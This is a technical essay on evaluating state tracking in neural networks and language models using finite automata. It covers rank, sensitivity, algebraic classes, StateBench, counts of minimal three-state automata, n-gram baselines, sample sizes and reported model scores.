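An automaton's rank is the number of independent patterns of prediction among its states. Each state has a list of scores, one for each symbol and one for ending the string, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the lists of all 16 states in an automaton are combinations of the same two lists, the rank is 2. Borenstein and colleagues proved that to reproduce an automaton's distribution exactly, a network needs at least as many activations in its final vector as the automaton's rank.

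More states made learning harder, but the coefficient for states is about a sixth of the coefficient for rank in recurrent networks and a fifth in transformers. This comparison probably understates the role of states somewhat. The rank can never exceed the number of states, so the coefficient for rank may include some of the difficulty that extra states bring. The experiment also kept the amount of training data fixed, used the same training settings for every language, and left out the half of the automata with the longest expected strings.

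The negative coefficient for entropy is plausible. If the next symbol is almost random in every state, a network can imitate the automaton well without tracking the automaton's state.

### When the state is written down

In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested the other skill, running a known automaton. Their prompt lists every transition in a sentence such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk." The states are nouns and the actions are adjectives, so the meanings of the words give no clue to the transitions. In each turn of a conversation, the model receives an action and replies with the new state.

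The study used two scores. Turn accuracy is the share of replies that follow correctly from the state the model gave in its previous reply, even if that state was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of replies that match the true path from the start state. Suppose a model wrongly says "tree" in its second reply, then moves correctly from "tree" in its third. The third reply counts as correct for turn accuracy but usually not for task accuracy.

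With four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better on both scores, but even the largest, Qwen3-235b, reached a task accuracy of only about 50%. In the smaller models, turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the models' own earlier errors, which remain in context and make further errors more likely, but the growing length of the conversation could also lower accuracy.

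The main comparison used two automata with 80 transitions each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. Both models in this comparison, Qwen3-235b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did much better with 40 states. After 50 steps, Gemini's task accuracy was 100% with 40 states and about 50% with 2.

This result is the opposite of what we would expect if the number of states measured how hard an automaton is to run. The models in this test never had to remember the state, because their last reply already contained it, so in that respect a 40-state automaton is no harder than a 2-state one.

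It is less clear why two states and 40 actions were so hard. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble finding the right rule among the 40 that begin with the same state. However, the 40-state automaton also has 40 rules that contain the same action. Their explanation therefore works only if models look for the state first, or if the prompt groups the rules by state, which puts the 40-state automaton's two rules for each state next to each other.

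The figure of 50% is also hard to interpret because Samiei and colleagues define task accuracy in two ways that are not equivalent. One requires the current reply to match the true state, and the other requires every reply so far to be correct. Under the first definition, a model guessing between two states would score 50%. Under the second, an error rate of only 1.4% per turn would reduce the score to 50% after 50 turns, if the errors were independent.

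In a last experiment, with four states and five actions, the model received two actions per turn and had to reply with the state after both, and its performance collapsed. When the researchers let it reason in writing first, it noted the intermediate state and did much better. The version without written reasoning is the only one of their conditions in which a model has to remember a state it has not written down, and it has to do so for just one step.

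### Why two-state parity is hard for transformers

Parity is hard for transformers to learn even though it requires only one bit of memory. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that some formal models of transformers can express parity, yet real transformers consistently struggle to learn it on long strings. So the problem lies in training, and the usual explanation involves a property called sensitivity.

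The sensitivity of a rule at a particular string is the number of positions where changing the symbol would change the verdict. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length. Three rules with two states each, over the letters a and b, have very different values at length 20:

| Rule | State count | Average sensitivity at length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| even number of a's | 2 | 20 |
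| ends in a | 2 | 1 |
| contains an a | 2 | 0.00004 |

For parity, changing any letter changes the answer. For "ends in a", only changing the last letter does. For "contains an a", changing one letter changes the answer only if the string has no a, in which case any of the 20 letters will do, or exactly one a, in which case it must be that letter. Across all the strings of 20 letters, of which there are more than a million, there are only 40 positions where a change affects the answer.

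Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the error. Training is unlikely to settle at such a minimum, because even the small weight changes that training makes would sharply increase the error there. When they trained transformers on increasingly long inputs, the minima became steeper for parity, but their steepness changed little for the majority rule, which tests whether most of the symbols are 1s.

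Roughly, attention works by averaging over positions. Changing one letter in a string of a thousand can shift an average over the whole string by only about a thousandth, and for parity the network has to turn that shift into the opposite answer. This requires finely tuned weights, and the tuning has to be finer for longer strings.

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. Amiri and colleagues report that the minima are much less steep when the model does this. Once the running parity is in the text, the next parity depends only on that token and the next letter. The verdicts in the transducer task help in the same way.

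### Three automata with sixty states

Parity shows that a language with few states can be hard. To test whether structure matters when the number of states is the same, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compared three tasks built on groups of 60 elements. A group is a set of reversible moves in which making any two moves in sequence has the same effect as some single move. The model reads a string of moves and must name the single move with the same effect as the whole string. An automaton that does this needs one state for each move in the group, so all three tasks have 60 states and require just under six bits of memory.

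The first group is the turns of a minute hand, where only the total matters. The second combines a counter modulo 5 with the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. The third contains the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. The order of the moves matters in the second and third groups.

The minute hand and the four-object group can both be built in stages from counters modulo 2, 3 or 5, where the step of one counter may depend on the others. Groups that can be built this way are called soluble. The third group, the five-object group, is the only one of the three that is not soluble.

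Merrill and colleagues proved that transformers and common state-space models, a recurrent-style family whose designers hoped it would track state better, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. Theorists conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹. If so, no fixed transformer can solve the five-object task at every length. The limit does not rule out solving the other two tasks, or any task on short strings.

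Automata with up to four states never reach this limit, because their letters can permute at most four states and all groups of permutations of four objects are soluble. The smallest automata that reach it have five states. One example is a shell game with a ball under one of five cups, in which each of four letters swaps two neighbouring cups and the automaton accepts when the ball is under the first cup.

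### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends this idea to four levels. It relies on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite automaton can be built as a cascade of a few basic components. An automaton's level depends on which components are necessary to build it, and each level includes the ones above it in the table.

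| Level | What an update can do | Example in code | A small automaton at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | set a value once, permanently | `let x = 4` | contains an a (2 states) |
| aperiodic | replace a value with a new one | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | ends in a (2 states) |
| soluble | change a value by an amount | `x = x + 5` | even number of a's (2 states) |
| general | exchange values between variables | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | ball under five cups (5 states) |

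Two-state automata occur at each of the first three levels. Of the 112 minimal two-state automata over three letters, 14 are r-trivial, 24 are aperiodic but not r-trivial, and the remaining 74 are soluble but not aperiodic, because at least one letter swaps the two states.

The benchmark, StateBench, consists of programs in which a model has to work out the final value of every variable. Each program has 2 to 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 assignments. The researchers first generate a program at the general level, which mixes swaps with assignments of constants. They then derive three easier versions from it. The soluble version replaces each swap with an increment, and the aperiodic version replaces it with the value the swap would have copied. In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value.

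All four versions have the same number of variables and distinct values, and their assignments are in the same places. The variables can have a huge number of joint states, such as 100 million for four variables with 100 possible values each. If the number of joint states determined a program's difficulty, the four versions should be about equally hard.

The researchers trained six kinds of network, each with 275 million parameters, on programs of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs of up to 64,000 assignments. They used transformers, Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent design that stores a matrix of activations and updates it at every token), and hybrids of the two.

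| Architecture | r-trivial, aperiodic and soluble | General |
|---|---|---|
| transformer without position encoding | fails beyond the training lengths | not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| transformer with rotary position encoding | fails beyond about 10 times the training lengths | not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, positive eigenvalues only | correct at all lengths | learned, but fails beyond the training lengths |
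| Gated DeltaNet, positive and negative eigenvalues | correct at all lengths | learned, and holds up to about 10 times the training lengths |
| hybrids | almost perfect at all lengths | like Gated DeltaNet; those with negative eigenvalues hold for longer |

The eigenvalues determine what an update can do to a stored value. A negative eigenvalue can reverse the value's sign, and a second reversal restores it, which is a natural way to track parity. Earlier theory held that networks of this kind with only non-negative eigenvalues could not compute parity, so their success at the soluble level was a surprise. The earlier proof assumed exact arithmetic, however, and the researchers found a construction that relies on rounding. When every product is rounded to the nearest 1/25, the same update takes the vector (9/25, 8/25) to (10/25, 7/25) and back again. Such a network can therefore count modulo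 2, though the trained networks may do it in some other way.

Theory predicted the transformers' performance less well. An idealized transformer with enough numerical precision can solve every problem in the soluble class, but the trained transformers failed on long programs even at the r-trivial level. An automaton's algebraic class limits what an architecture can express, but a trained model may learn much less than that limit allows.

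Sensitivity accounts for part of the pattern. The researchers measured it as the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final result. The median was 0.08 for the r-trivial and aperiodic programs, 0.76 for the soluble ones and 0.75 for the general ones. Within the general level, the more sensitive programs were also harder. But the soluble and general programs are about equally sensitive, and Gated DeltaNet solved the soluble ones at every length while failing on long general ones, so sensitivity alone does not explain that gap.

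The order of difficulty was similar for language models with no special training on the task. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 and a hybrid version of it, did well on r-trivial programs and reached about 90% on aperiodic ones. On general programs of any length, they did no better than chance among five possible answers. The researchers wrote each program in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms, and these scores are for each model's best format. Some small models solved r-trivial programs almost perfectly in one format but were close to chance in another.

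They also tested four leading commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic programs. On soluble and general programs, their accuracy fell with length and dropped to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The aperiodic programs are a useful control because they show that the models can find information in inputs of this length. But to solve an aperiodic program, a model only has to find the last assignment to each variable, whereas in a soluble program it has to combine many updates. If it writes out each update, its working may become very long. The models may therefore fail on soluble programs either because they lose track of the state or because they don't carry out enough steps.

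### What to report beside the state count

These results suggest that a test should report four things along with the number of states. One is the size of the alphabet. Almeida and colleagues count 1,028 minimal three-state automata over two letters, 41,928 over three and 1,352,732 over four, so each added letter makes the search 30 to 40 times as large. The number of symbols also clearly affected the transformers of Borenstein and colleagues, and the number of actions clearly affected the models that Samiei and colleagues tested.

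The report should also give the lengths of the training and test strings. Expected length was the strongest predictor for transformers in Borenstein and colleagues' regression, and most of the differences between architectures on StateBench appear only on strings longer than those used in training.

The other two measures are the automaton's algebraic class and whether a fixed window of recent tokens is enough. Neither follows from the other. The class depends only on how the letters change the states, whereas whether a window is enough also depends on the verdicts in the prompt. The table's last column assumes a verdict after every letter.

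| Rule | State count | Letters | Class | Shortest sufficient n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends in aa | 3 | 2 | aperiodic | 4-gram |
| ends in aa after deleting every c | 3 | 3 | aperiodic | none |
| digit sum modulo 3, letters b and c | 3 | 2 | soluble | 5-gram |
| digit sum modulo 3, letters a, b and c | 3 | 3 | soluble | none |
| ball under the first of five cups | 5 | 4 | general | none |
| tenth letter from the end is an a | 1,024 | 2 | aperiodic | 20-gram |

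Three-state automata cannot go beyond the soluble level, so the window matters most for them. A window is enough when no letter keeps the two aliased states ambiguous. Counting the possible destinations of each letter shows that this holds for 21,504 of the 41,928 minimal three-state automata over three letters, so a complete 5-gram table would solve 51% of them.

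## Sampling the automata and the test strings

A 5-gram table can solve about half of all minimal three-state automata, so a test score depends on which automata the examiner draws. It also depends on the test strings.

### Drawing an automaton

Gupta and colleagues randomly pick a start state, a next state for each of the nine pairs of state and letter, and a verdict for each state. They discard the automaton and start again if all three states have the same verdict or if any state is unreachable from the start state.

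Every automaton that passes is equally likely. If all states are reachable, a renaming that leaves the start state and the transitions unchanged must leave every state unchanged. Each automaton therefore has exactly six equally likely versions under renaming.

However, the sampler does not check whether the automaton is minimal. Suppose we split the odd state of the automaton for "an even number of a's" into two copies, with b moving the automaton from one copy to the other. The new automaton has three reachable states and both verdicts, so it passes. But the two copies are equivalent, and the last verdict still gives the parity.

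### How many automata have a hidden state

The following count is not from Gupta and colleagues. It applies their two checks to every possible table.

With the start state fixed, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 transition tables. In 3⁶ = 729 of them, the start state leads only to itself. In another 3,024, the automaton reaches exactly one other state: there are two choices for that state, 7 × 8 ways to fill in the two reachable rows, and 27 ways to fill in the third. All three states are reachable in the remaining 15,930 tables, or 7,965 if we ignore the names of the two other states. Sequence *A006690* in the OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences, also gives 7,965. Six of the eight ways to assign verdicts use both verdicts, so 6 × 7,965 = 47,790 automata pass.

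To classify them, let p and q be the two states that share a verdict and r the third. A letter can act on p and q in nine ways. Three merge them, four lead to different verdicts and so reveal the state, and two keep the pair ambiguous. If no letter reveals the state, the automaton reduces to two states. Otherwise, a fixed window is enough only if no letter keeps the pair ambiguous.

We then have to leave out the tables with unreachable states:

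- **The start state is r.** Its row leads to both p and q in 12 of 27 cases. In 14 cases it leads to only one of them, which must then lead to the other.
- **The start state is p or q.** We can call it p. We subtract the tables in which r is out of reach, and those in which p leads to r but neither p nor r leads to q.

| | No letter reveals | Some reveal, none keep | Some reveal, some keep |
|---|---|---|---|
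| T: ways to fill in the rows of p and q | 125 | 316 | 288 |
| A: of these, p leads to q on some letter | 98 | 199 | 216 |
| B: of these, r is out of reach from p | 64 | 7 | 12 |
| C: of these, p leads to r but never directly to q | 19 | 110 | 60 |
| Start state r: 12T + 14A | 2,872 | 6,578 | 6,480 |
| Start state p or q: 2 × (27(T − B) − 8C) | 2,990 | 14,926 | 13,944 |
| Total | 5,862 | 21,504 | 20,424 |
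| Share of 47,790 | 12.3% | 45.0% | 42.7% |

The last two columns add up to 41,928 minimal automata, the number that *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) also gives.

About one automaton in eight has no hidden state, and fewer than half require memory over an unlimited distance, so an average over all of them mixes three different tests. Before testing any model, an examiner should minimize each automaton and check for a letter that keeps the pair ambiguous. Both steps take almost no computing time. The examiner can then discard the unsuitable automata or report each class separately.

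Gupta and colleagues sort their automata afterwards by the smallest n for which an n-gram model answers at least 28 of 30 questions correctly. This measures how hard each automaton was on the sampled strings, so an automaton can be classed as easy even if no n-gram model, however large its n, would be correct on all strings.

### States that the automaton leaves for good

Some automata have a hidden state only at the beginning of a string. Consider the rule "the first letter other than a is b". The automaton stays in its start state while it reads a's, then moves permanently to an accepting state if the next letter is b or a rejecting state if it is c. The start state and the final rejecting state are aliased, and reading a's doesn't distinguish them, so in principle no window is long enough. But the chance that ten random letters are all a's is 1 in 59,049, so after ten letters a model that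 repeats the last verdict will almost always be right.

Of the 47,790 automata, 2,706 have at least one absorbing state, which the automaton can never leave. In the slowest of these, a random string takes 12 letters on average to reach such a state. Another 3,822 automata eventually leave their start state for good and then move between the other two states. If those two states have different verdicts, the last verdict identifies the current state. If they have the same verdict, the verdict never changes again.

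Together these make up 13.7% of the automata. The examiner can exclude them by requiring every state to be reachable from every other. Of the 20,424 automata for which no window is long enough, 18,324 meet this condition. These 18,324 are 38.3% of all the automata the sampler produces.

### Drawing the strings

For the transducer task, Gupta and colleagues draw strings of 30 random letters. They discard an automaton only if 30 such strings are all accepted or all rejected. This removes few unbalanced automata. One that accepts 90% of strings passes about 96% of the time, and a model that always answers 1 will be right on it 90% of the time.

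In the sequence completion task, they draw ten-letter strings until the automaton accepts one, and give up after 50 failures. They make a trial run for each automaton and discard the automaton if the run fails. An automaton that accepts one string in twenty will fail the trial about nine times in ten, while one that accepts nineteen in twenty will almost never fail. They note that this filter slightly favours automata with two accepting states.

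Counting accepted strings avoids the problem. Let N_m(q) be the number of m-letter strings that lead from state q to an accepting state. N_0(q) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise, and N_m(q) is the sum of N_{m−1}(δ(q, σ)) over all letters σ. To draw an accepted string of length m, the examiner begins at the start state, chooses each letter σ with probability N_{m−1}(δ(q, σ)) / N_m(q), and repeats this from the new state with m reduced by one until m is 0. Every accepted string of the chosen length is equally likely, and the method fails only if no such string exists.

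We should choose a test string's length before its letters. If we draw uniformly from all strings of up to ten letters over a, b and c, two-thirds will have exactly ten letters. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) pick a length at random and then a string of that length. They also decide beforehand whether each string should be one the automaton accepts, so that half of them are.

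For the transducer task, a test with equal numbers of 0s and 1s can still include questions that a model can answer without tracking the hidden state. In the modulo-3 task, the answer after `1b` is always 0. The examiner can avoid this problem by asking only questions that end in `0b` or `0c` and choosing the strings so that the hidden state is r1 half the time. A 3-gram model will then score 50%.

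Strings can also be too short to distinguish all of an automaton's states. In a minimal automaton with n states, n−1 letters are enough to reach any state, and n−2 more are enough to separate it from any other. Strings of up to 2n−3 letters are therefore enough, which means 3 letters for three states and 17 for ten. This bound assumes well-chosen strings, and random strings may need to be much longer.

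To test memory over a distance, the examiner also has to insert long runs of the letter that keeps the states ambiguous, because random strings rarely contain them. About 7% of random 30-letter strings from a three-letter alphabet contain five a's in a row, and about 1 in 4,000 contain ten.

The verdicts in the prompt do not always determine the answer to a question, which is why the brute-force vote of Gupta and colleagues was right only 96.4% of the time in the transducer task. The examiner can run the same vote in advance and mark the questions on which the automata that fit those verdicts disagree.

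### Rejected strings that look acceptable

If a model has to classify strings as in or out of the language, the test also needs strings outside it. Random strings are often too easy to reject. One example is the language of strings that repeat `01`, such as `010101`. Only 1 in 32 random strings of zeros and ones starts with `01010`, so a network that checks just the first five symbols will reject about 97% of longer random strings.

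Butoi and colleagues therefore use random strings for only half of their attempts to produce a rejected string. For the other half, they take an accepted string and make one or more random edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol. They make one edit with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. An edited string may still be in the language, so they check it with the automaton and try again if it is accepted. If they replace one symbol in a 40-symbol string of repeated `01`, the change falls within the first five symbols only one time in eight.

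These near misses were harder. For two languages, repeated `01` and brackets nested at most three deep, the researchers compared a transformer's error on each rejected string with the fewest edits needed to turn it into an accepted one. The transformer did worst at about one or two edits, although its training data contained many such strings. This comparison used only 50 rejected strings per language.

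Butoi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical if almost every string is in the language. For "contains an a" over three letters, the automaton rejects fewer than one in ten million random 40-letter strings. A simple alternative for a DFA is to swap its accepting and rejecting states. The new automaton accepts the strings that the original rejects, and the counting method can draw from those.

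Near misses may also fail to test the hidden state. In the modulo-3 task, whether a string with a long run of a's is accepted can depend on the letter before the run. If that letter is the first of 22, a random replacement would change it only once in 22 attempts on average. It is better to use the transition table to build pairs of strings that differ in that letter.

### Tokens and text format

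A language model may read several letters, such as `abc`, as one token. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this in the sequence completion task by separating the letters with commas and spaces, but accuracy fell for every model that gave usable answers, in several cases by more than 20 percentage points.

Another check tested whether the models could read unseparated letters at all. Each model had to say whether a string fitted the rule "ab followed by one or more copies of abc". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 were right on all 100 strings, so reading the letters was not the obstacle for these models. Some smaller models did much worse, but a model's score on this check did not predict its score on the completion task.

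Changing the format can affect results more than changing the model, as it did in StateBench, which presented the same programs in six formats. A test should use at least two formats and report the results for each.

The examiner must also decide in advance how to score answers that a program cannot read. Gupta and colleagues exclude these answers, so a model with 25 correct answers, one wrong answer and four unreadable ones scores 25 out of 26. When they counted unreadable answers as wrong, GPT-4o fell eight places in the sequence completion ranking, but the transducer ranking did not change.

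### Familiar automata

Random sampling is meant to keep a model from recognizing a textbook rule. It prevents the examiner from favouring well-known rules but can't guarantee that a rule is new to the model.

There are so few three-state languages that a large model's training data could include examples of all of them. One example string with 30 letters and 30 verdicts takes about 60 tokens, so one example for each of the 42,042 languages that a three-state table can recognize would take only 2.5 million tokens, while large models train on trillions. Many of these languages are also variants of each other. *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* points out that swapping all the verdicts turns a language into its complement, and that the three letters can be rearranged in six ways. The 41,928 languages that need three states therefore include only about 3,500 that differ by more than a relabeling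 of letters or verdicts.

The sampler also reintroduces the most familiar rules. Its 5,862 automata that reduce to two states represent at most 112 languages, including parity and "contains an a". On average, each of these languages is at least 52 times as likely to be sampled as any one three-state language.

Gupta and colleagues note that the three-state set is too small to guarantee novelty and that larger automata would solve this. Multiplying the OEIS count for six states by the 64 ways to assign verdicts gives about 37 trillion automata, and a 60-token example of each would take more than 2,000 trillion tokens. But a single short prompt would no longer be enough to identify a six-state automaton.

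A rule's familiarity may matter less than expected, at least when the model sees only examples. The modulo-3 rule is better known than most, yet the two language models that Gupta and colleagues studied in detail did worse on it than on the average automaton. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote out its reasoning for 1,000 questions and never mentioned a sum or a modulus.

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, found a much larger effect in a different task, where the model receives a description of the language and has to write out the automaton. They compared 90 problems whose solutions were available online with 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining several conditions in unusual ways. For the other 120, they generated random automata and converted them into regular expressions, which are formulas that describe a set of strings. They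 checked whether the handwritten problems were new by searching textbooks, code repositories and the top 100 Google results.

| Model | Problems available online | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.12% |

Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models mainly rely on memorized solutions, but the new problems also tend to be large. According to the sizes they give for their difficulty levels, 139 of the 180 need automata with at least six states, and they did not match the new and familiar problems for size. In their example, the familiar rule is "the third letter from the end is an a", which needs eight states. The new rule requires an a in fourth place from the end and also forbids bb anywhere before an a. Its minimal automaton works out to 17 states. All three models solved the first and failed the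 second, but they might have failed on a familiar 17-state automaton too.

Their check for correct answers could also miss errors. It compares the two automata on all strings of up to six letters and on 2,000 random strings of 7 to 15 letters, but two different 17-state automata may agree on every string of up to 31 letters. At least two reviewers inspected each answer, but it would have been easy to compare the automata exactly using the minimization procedure.

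To separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty, an examiner would need to compare known automata with random ones that have the same number of states and letters, accept the same share of strings and require the same class of memory.

### How many automata a test needs

Gupta and colleagues tested the most expensive models on 30 automata and the open-weight models on 1,000, with 30 questions for each automaton. In the sequence completion task, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±6 percentage points with 30 automata and ±1.3 with 1,000.

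The width of such an interval is roughly 1.96 × s / √N on either side, where N is the number of automata and s is the standard deviation of a model's scores across automata. Solving for s gives about 17 points from the smaller samples and 21 from the larger ones. With s = 20, we can estimate what other sample sizes would give:

| Automata | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±4 points |
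| 170 | ±3 points |
| 400 | ±2 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.2 points |

Thirty automata with 30 questions each give 900 answers. If these were independent, a score of 75% would have an interval of ±2.8 points. The actual interval is about twice as wide because answers about the same automaton tend to be right or wrong together. A model that has worked out an automaton's rule will get most of the 30 questions right, and one that has misunderstood the rule will repeat its mistake. The 900 answers therefore contain about as much information as 200 independent ones.

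N has to count automata rather than strings, because more questions about the same 30 automata would barely narrow the interval. Even with unlimited questions, it would be wider than ±5 points, since these automata may be easier or harder than average. Asking one question about each of 900 different automata would give the same number of answers and an interval of ±2.8 points.

Comparisons are more precise when both predictors are tested on the same automata, because a hard automaton usually lowers both scores. Gupta and colleagues compute the difference in score for each automaton, then use a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples these differences to see how much their average varies. In one experiment, they ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 automata in the transducer task with two settings for output randomness. Each score had an interval of about ±3.4 points, but the interval for the difference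 was only about ±0.8 points.

Small samples also make the mix of automata unpredictable. On average, 12.8 of 30 automata from the sampler will defeat every window, but the number can easily be as low as 8 or as high as 18. Two studies could use the same sampler and still end up with quite different tests. To measure performance on this class to within 3 points, an examiner would need about 170 such automata, and would have to draw and classify about 400 from the sampler to find them.

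## Comparing a model with predictors that keep no state

A score of 88% on random automata is hard to interpret without knowing what a predictor that keeps no state would score on the same questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran several simple predictors alongside the language models. They also ran an exhaustive search to estimate the highest score the examples allow.

### The baselines

In the transducer task, the simplest baseline gives the same answer every time. Gupta and colleagues score "always 0" and "always 1" on each automaton and keep the better one, so they choose the answer after seeing the results. This baseline averages 68.9%.

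The n-gram models predict the token that most often followed the last n−1 tokens earlier in the prompt. If there is no majority, they predict the token that followed the latest match, and if there is no match, they back off to a shorter context.

The brute-force vote among all three-state automata that fit the prompt is close to the best possible predictor, because it starts with the right set of candidates and counts them equally.

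The sequence completion task needs different versions of these baselines because the answer is a string of one to five letters. The lowest baseline is a random five-letter string. The next, called common suffix, ignores the prefix. It multiplies the length of each ending in the 30 accepted examples by the number of examples with that ending, and answers with the ending that has the highest product. In the sample prompt that Gupta and colleagues print, 14 examples end in `a` and 7 end in `ca`, so the two tie at 14.

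The n-gram version searches the examples for the last n−1 letters of the prefix and proposes whatever most often completes the string from there. The prefix in the sample prompt is `caacb`. A 6-gram model finds it in `acaacbccac`, which suggests `ccac`, and in `caacbcaaab`, which suggests `caaab`. The second answer must be correct, since it reproduces an accepted example. (By the stated sampling rules, no example should begin with the prefix, so this prompt seems to be a slip.)

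For brute force, the search considers all 243 five-letter completions and picks the one that most of the automata that fit the examples accept.

### How far a window gets on the modulo-3 task

The scores of real n-gram models depend partly on how many examples the prompt contains. To isolate the effect of the window, suppose an n-gram model has unlimited data and so makes the best possible prediction for every context. The task is to add digits modulo 3, with the letters a, b and c equally likely. After one random letter, each of the three remainders already has probability 1/3.

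Take a window that contains one verdict, then m pairs of a letter and its verdict, then the new letter. That is 2m+2 tokens, so the model is a (2m+3)-gram. It can go wrong only if three things happen together:

- The first verdict in the window is 0, which has probability 2/3. After a 1, the automaton is certainly in r0.
- All m letters in the pairs are a's, which has probability 3^(−m). Any b or c would reveal which of r1 and r2 the automaton was in.
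- The new letter is b or c, which has probability 2/3. After another a, the verdict would simply stay 0.

In that case r1 and r2 are equally likely and lead to different verdicts, so any prediction is wrong half the time. The share of positions with an error is

2/3 · 3^(−m) · 2/3 · 1/2 = (2/9) · 3^(−m).

| Predictor | m | Accuracy with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | – | 66.7% |
| 3-gram | 0 | 77.8% |
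| 5-gram | 1 | 92.6% |
| 7-gram | 2 | 97.5% |
| 9-gram | 3 | 99.2% |

The 4-gram, 6-gram and 8-gram models each score the same as the model one size smaller. Their extra token is a letter without the verdict before it, which doesn't help here. For example, `b0` is equally likely to mean a move from r0 to r1 or from r1 to r2.

None of these predictors keeps a state, yet the 9-gram model would answer all 30 random questions correctly 78% of the time. An examiner would need about 120 random questions, on average, to see its first error.

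### What a run of a's does to a window

The errors in this calculation all occur after runs of a's, so an examiner can produce them deliberately. For example, the verdict is 0 after each of the first six letters of both baaaaab and caaaaab. But the automaton rejects baaaaab, which adds up to 2, and accepts caaaaab, which adds up to 3.

The window is identical in the two cases for any model up to a 13-gram. If half the questions are of each kind, every such model will be right exactly half the time, however much data it was trained on, while a predictor that tracks the remainder will always be right. The 9-gram model has a 92% chance of a perfect score on ten random questions, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance on ten drawn at random from these two kinds.

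Average accuracy on random strings is weak evidence of memory, because tracking state improves accuracy over a 9-gram model by less than one percentage point on those strings. After a long run of a's, the improvement is 50 percentage points.

Even a perfect score after long runs would not show how the model found the state. Since `a` never changes the remainder, a predictor could delete every `a` along with its verdict, turning `0b0a0a0a0b` into `0b0b`, and then find the answer in a 5-gram table. A transformer could do the same by attending to the most recent letter other than `a`, however far back it is. It would recover the state from the record in the prompt, without adding up the digits or carrying the remainder forward. To prevent this, the examiner can leave out the intermediate verdicts, so that every `b` and `c` in the string affects the answer.

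### How the language models scored

Gupta and colleagues tested 25 language models: 18 open-weight models with 7 to 71 billion parameters and 7 commercial models, the latest being GPT-5 from August 2025. For the five newest commercial models, the main scores come from the better of two prompts, one with a request to think step by step and one without. The other 20 models received only the prompt without that request.

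| Predictor | Transducer | Sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| brute force | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 5-gram | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 3-gram | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| 2-gram | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| common suffix | – | 84.7% |
| constant answer, or random letters | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 88.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 71.4% |
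| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.1% |

In the transducer task, no language model reached the 4-gram model's score. Qwen 2.5 7B came closest, and most of the open-weight models scored between the 3-gram and the 4-gram. Size made little difference. Llama 3 8B scored 87.5%, almost the same as Llama 3 70B. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 66.8%, slightly below the constant-answer baseline.

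The sequence completion scores are even less informative about memory. Common suffix does not read the prefix, yet it scored higher than every language model, though its lead over Claude could be due to chance. It does well because many three-state automata have a reset, so one ending can complete any prefix. A language model could therefore have outscored the others without using the prefix.

### Where the models lose points

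For the transducer task, Gupta and colleagues also report scores by difficulty class, which is determined by the smallest n-gram model that solves an automaton's sampled questions. The language models' accuracy fell fairly steadily as the classes got harder. The best language models did about as well as the 4-gram model on automata that it did not solve.

We would expect this result if the language models relied on short contexts, but the classes are biased in favour of the baselines. An automaton enters the 4-gram class because the 4-gram model did well on the same questions used to score it, so any correct answers it got by chance raise its score. Classifying the automata by their transition tables, or on a separate set of questions, would avoid this bias.

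The modulo-3 case study is more revealing because Gupta and colleagues split its 1,000 questions by whether the last verdict and the new letter determine the answer. These two determine it after `a`, `1b` or `1c`. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt that described the automaton as a house of three rooms, with red walls for 0, green walls for 1, and portals labeled A, B and C between rooms. The last column follows from the window formula.

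| Prompt ends in | Share of questions | Claude | 6-gram with 29 verdicts | 6-gram with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a`, `1b` or `1c` | 5/9 | 93.5% | 97.3% | 100% |
| `0b` or `0c` | 4/9 | 43.8% | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| all questions | 1 | about 71% | about 81% | 92.6% |

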